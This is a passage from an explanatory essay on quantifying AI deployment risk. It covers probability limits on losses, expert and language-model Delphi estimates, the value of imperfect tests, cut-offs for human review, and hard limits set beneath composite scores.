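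An organisation could set similar limits for AI, such as a chance below 10% of losing £1,000 or more, below 1% of losing £10,000 or more, and below 0.1% of losing £100,000 or more. P meets these limits, assuming it can't lose more than £1,000. Q has a chance of exactly 0.1% of losing £100,000, so the last limit blocks it. S passes if its chance of failure is 0.01% but not if it is 1%.

This rule needs more information than a single consequence rating, which assessors base on one chosen outcome. Weather forecasters get the extra information by running a simulation many times, and they can soon check their forecasts against the actual rainfall. AI developers usually have nothing comparable for rare failures.

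### Guesses with numbers

Critics can therefore say that probabilities for new AI systems are guesses, and the attempts so far partly support them. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions yet.

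They also tried replacing the experts with language models, which gave similar probabilities but predicted a lower total risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) likewise found that panels of language models came close to the human median on probabilities but not on counts. Using language models could make estimates cheaper, but estimates that match the experts' may contain the same mistakes.

The objection also applies to grades, because a grade is a guess too. An assessor who gives S a 1 for risk has guessed that its chance of failure is in the lowest band. Estimating that chance as a number lets other people see the guess and say where they disagree, which is Murray and colleagues' main reason for publishing their estimates.

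The organisation also may not need an exact chance of failure. With a loss of £100,000 and a gate at £50, S should pass if its chance of failure is below 0.05%. If every plausible estimate is below that, S should pass whichever one is right. If some are above it, the developer could aim for 5,990 tests without a failure, which would support a figure below 0.05% with 95% confidence.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that scores can compress uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when people compare different kinds of risk. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk scores, matrices and probability distributions. For S, reporting the range from 0.01% to 1% would be more honest than reporting either figure alone.

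### When a test is worth having

An organisation that has probabilities can work out what a test is worth before paying for it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost £1 million, and using the system would bring in £60,000 whether or not it has the flaw. The expected loss from the flaw is £100,000, which is more than £60,000, so without a test the organisation should refuse the system, and it would gain nothing.

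Now suppose the organisation can use the earlier probe, which catches 80% of flaws and raises false alarms for 5% of sound systems. The result is clean 87.5% of the time. The chance of a flaw is then 2.3% and the expected loss about 23, so deploying gains about 37. After an alarm, the organisation refuses the system. It should therefore pay up to 0.875 × 37.1, or 32.5, for the probe.

The probe that catches only 30% of flaws is worth nothing here. Even after a clean result, the chance of a flaw is 7.6% and the expected loss is 76, which is still more than 60, so the organisation would refuse the system whatever the result. With the same false alarm rate, a probe would have to catch more than about 45% of flaws to change the decision. Evidence about this flaw can be worth at most 54, the value of a perfect test, which would let the organisation deploy the system in the 90% of cases without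 a flaw.

The same probe can be worth more in a different decision.

| Benefit of using the system | Decision without a test | Value of the 80% probe | Value of the 30% probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Refuse | 32.5 | 0 |
| 120 | Deploy | 65 | 21 |

With a benefit of 120, the organisation would deploy the system untested. Even the weak probe is then useful, because an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw to 40% and stop the deployment. The multiplied score can't capture whether a probe's result could change the decision. Assessors might lower the shortfall rating by one grade for a clean result from either probe, even if the result gave them no reason to change their decision.

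Lonkar applies similar reasoning to human review. If a person's check costs c, a mistake costs L, and a share r of checked outputs are still wrong, the check is worthwhile when the chance that the output is right is below

1 − r − c/L

Suppose a check costs £5 and 2% of checked outputs are still wrong. If a mistake costs £500, a person should check every output that is less than 97% likely to be right. If a mistake costs £50, the cut-off falls to 88%. A company that used one cut-off for all its tasks would check too many outputs where mistakes are cheap or too few where they are expensive.

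### A score beneath hard limits

An organisation can also keep its composite score but stop using it to approve systems. Lonkar proposes this for software that reads financial documents, where a good average could hide errors in monetary amounts. Suppose amounts count for 20% of the average. A system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 0.8, which is higher than a system that scores 0.7 on everything.

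Lonkar therefore gives each critical kind of error its own limit, and a system must meet all of them at the upper end of a confidence interval, so a developer can't pass by running a few lucky tests. "A score may rank systems after feasibility has been established", Lonkar writes, but it shouldn't decide which systems are feasible. The published rule departs from this slightly by also setting a minimum for the average, which can stop a system that meets every limit. A high average still can't make up for a missed limit.

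An organisation might block any system that has a consequence of 5 and a shortfall of 4 or more, and refer every other system with a consequence of 5 to a reviewer. This rule blocks S, refers Q and permits P. The organisation could then use the product to decide which referred systems to review first. If the labels put two of them in the wrong order, one waits longer than it should, but neither is deployed because of the mistake.

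Too many hard limits would again block too many systems. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of seven independent checks through bad luck, about 30% of sound systems will fail at least one. Larger samples reduce that share, but they cost money.

A rule with too few limits can let through systems that should be reviewed. A system rated 4 on all three scales meets both limits above, but few people would want it to go straight into use. Its score of 64 could be a reason to send it to the reviewer as well.
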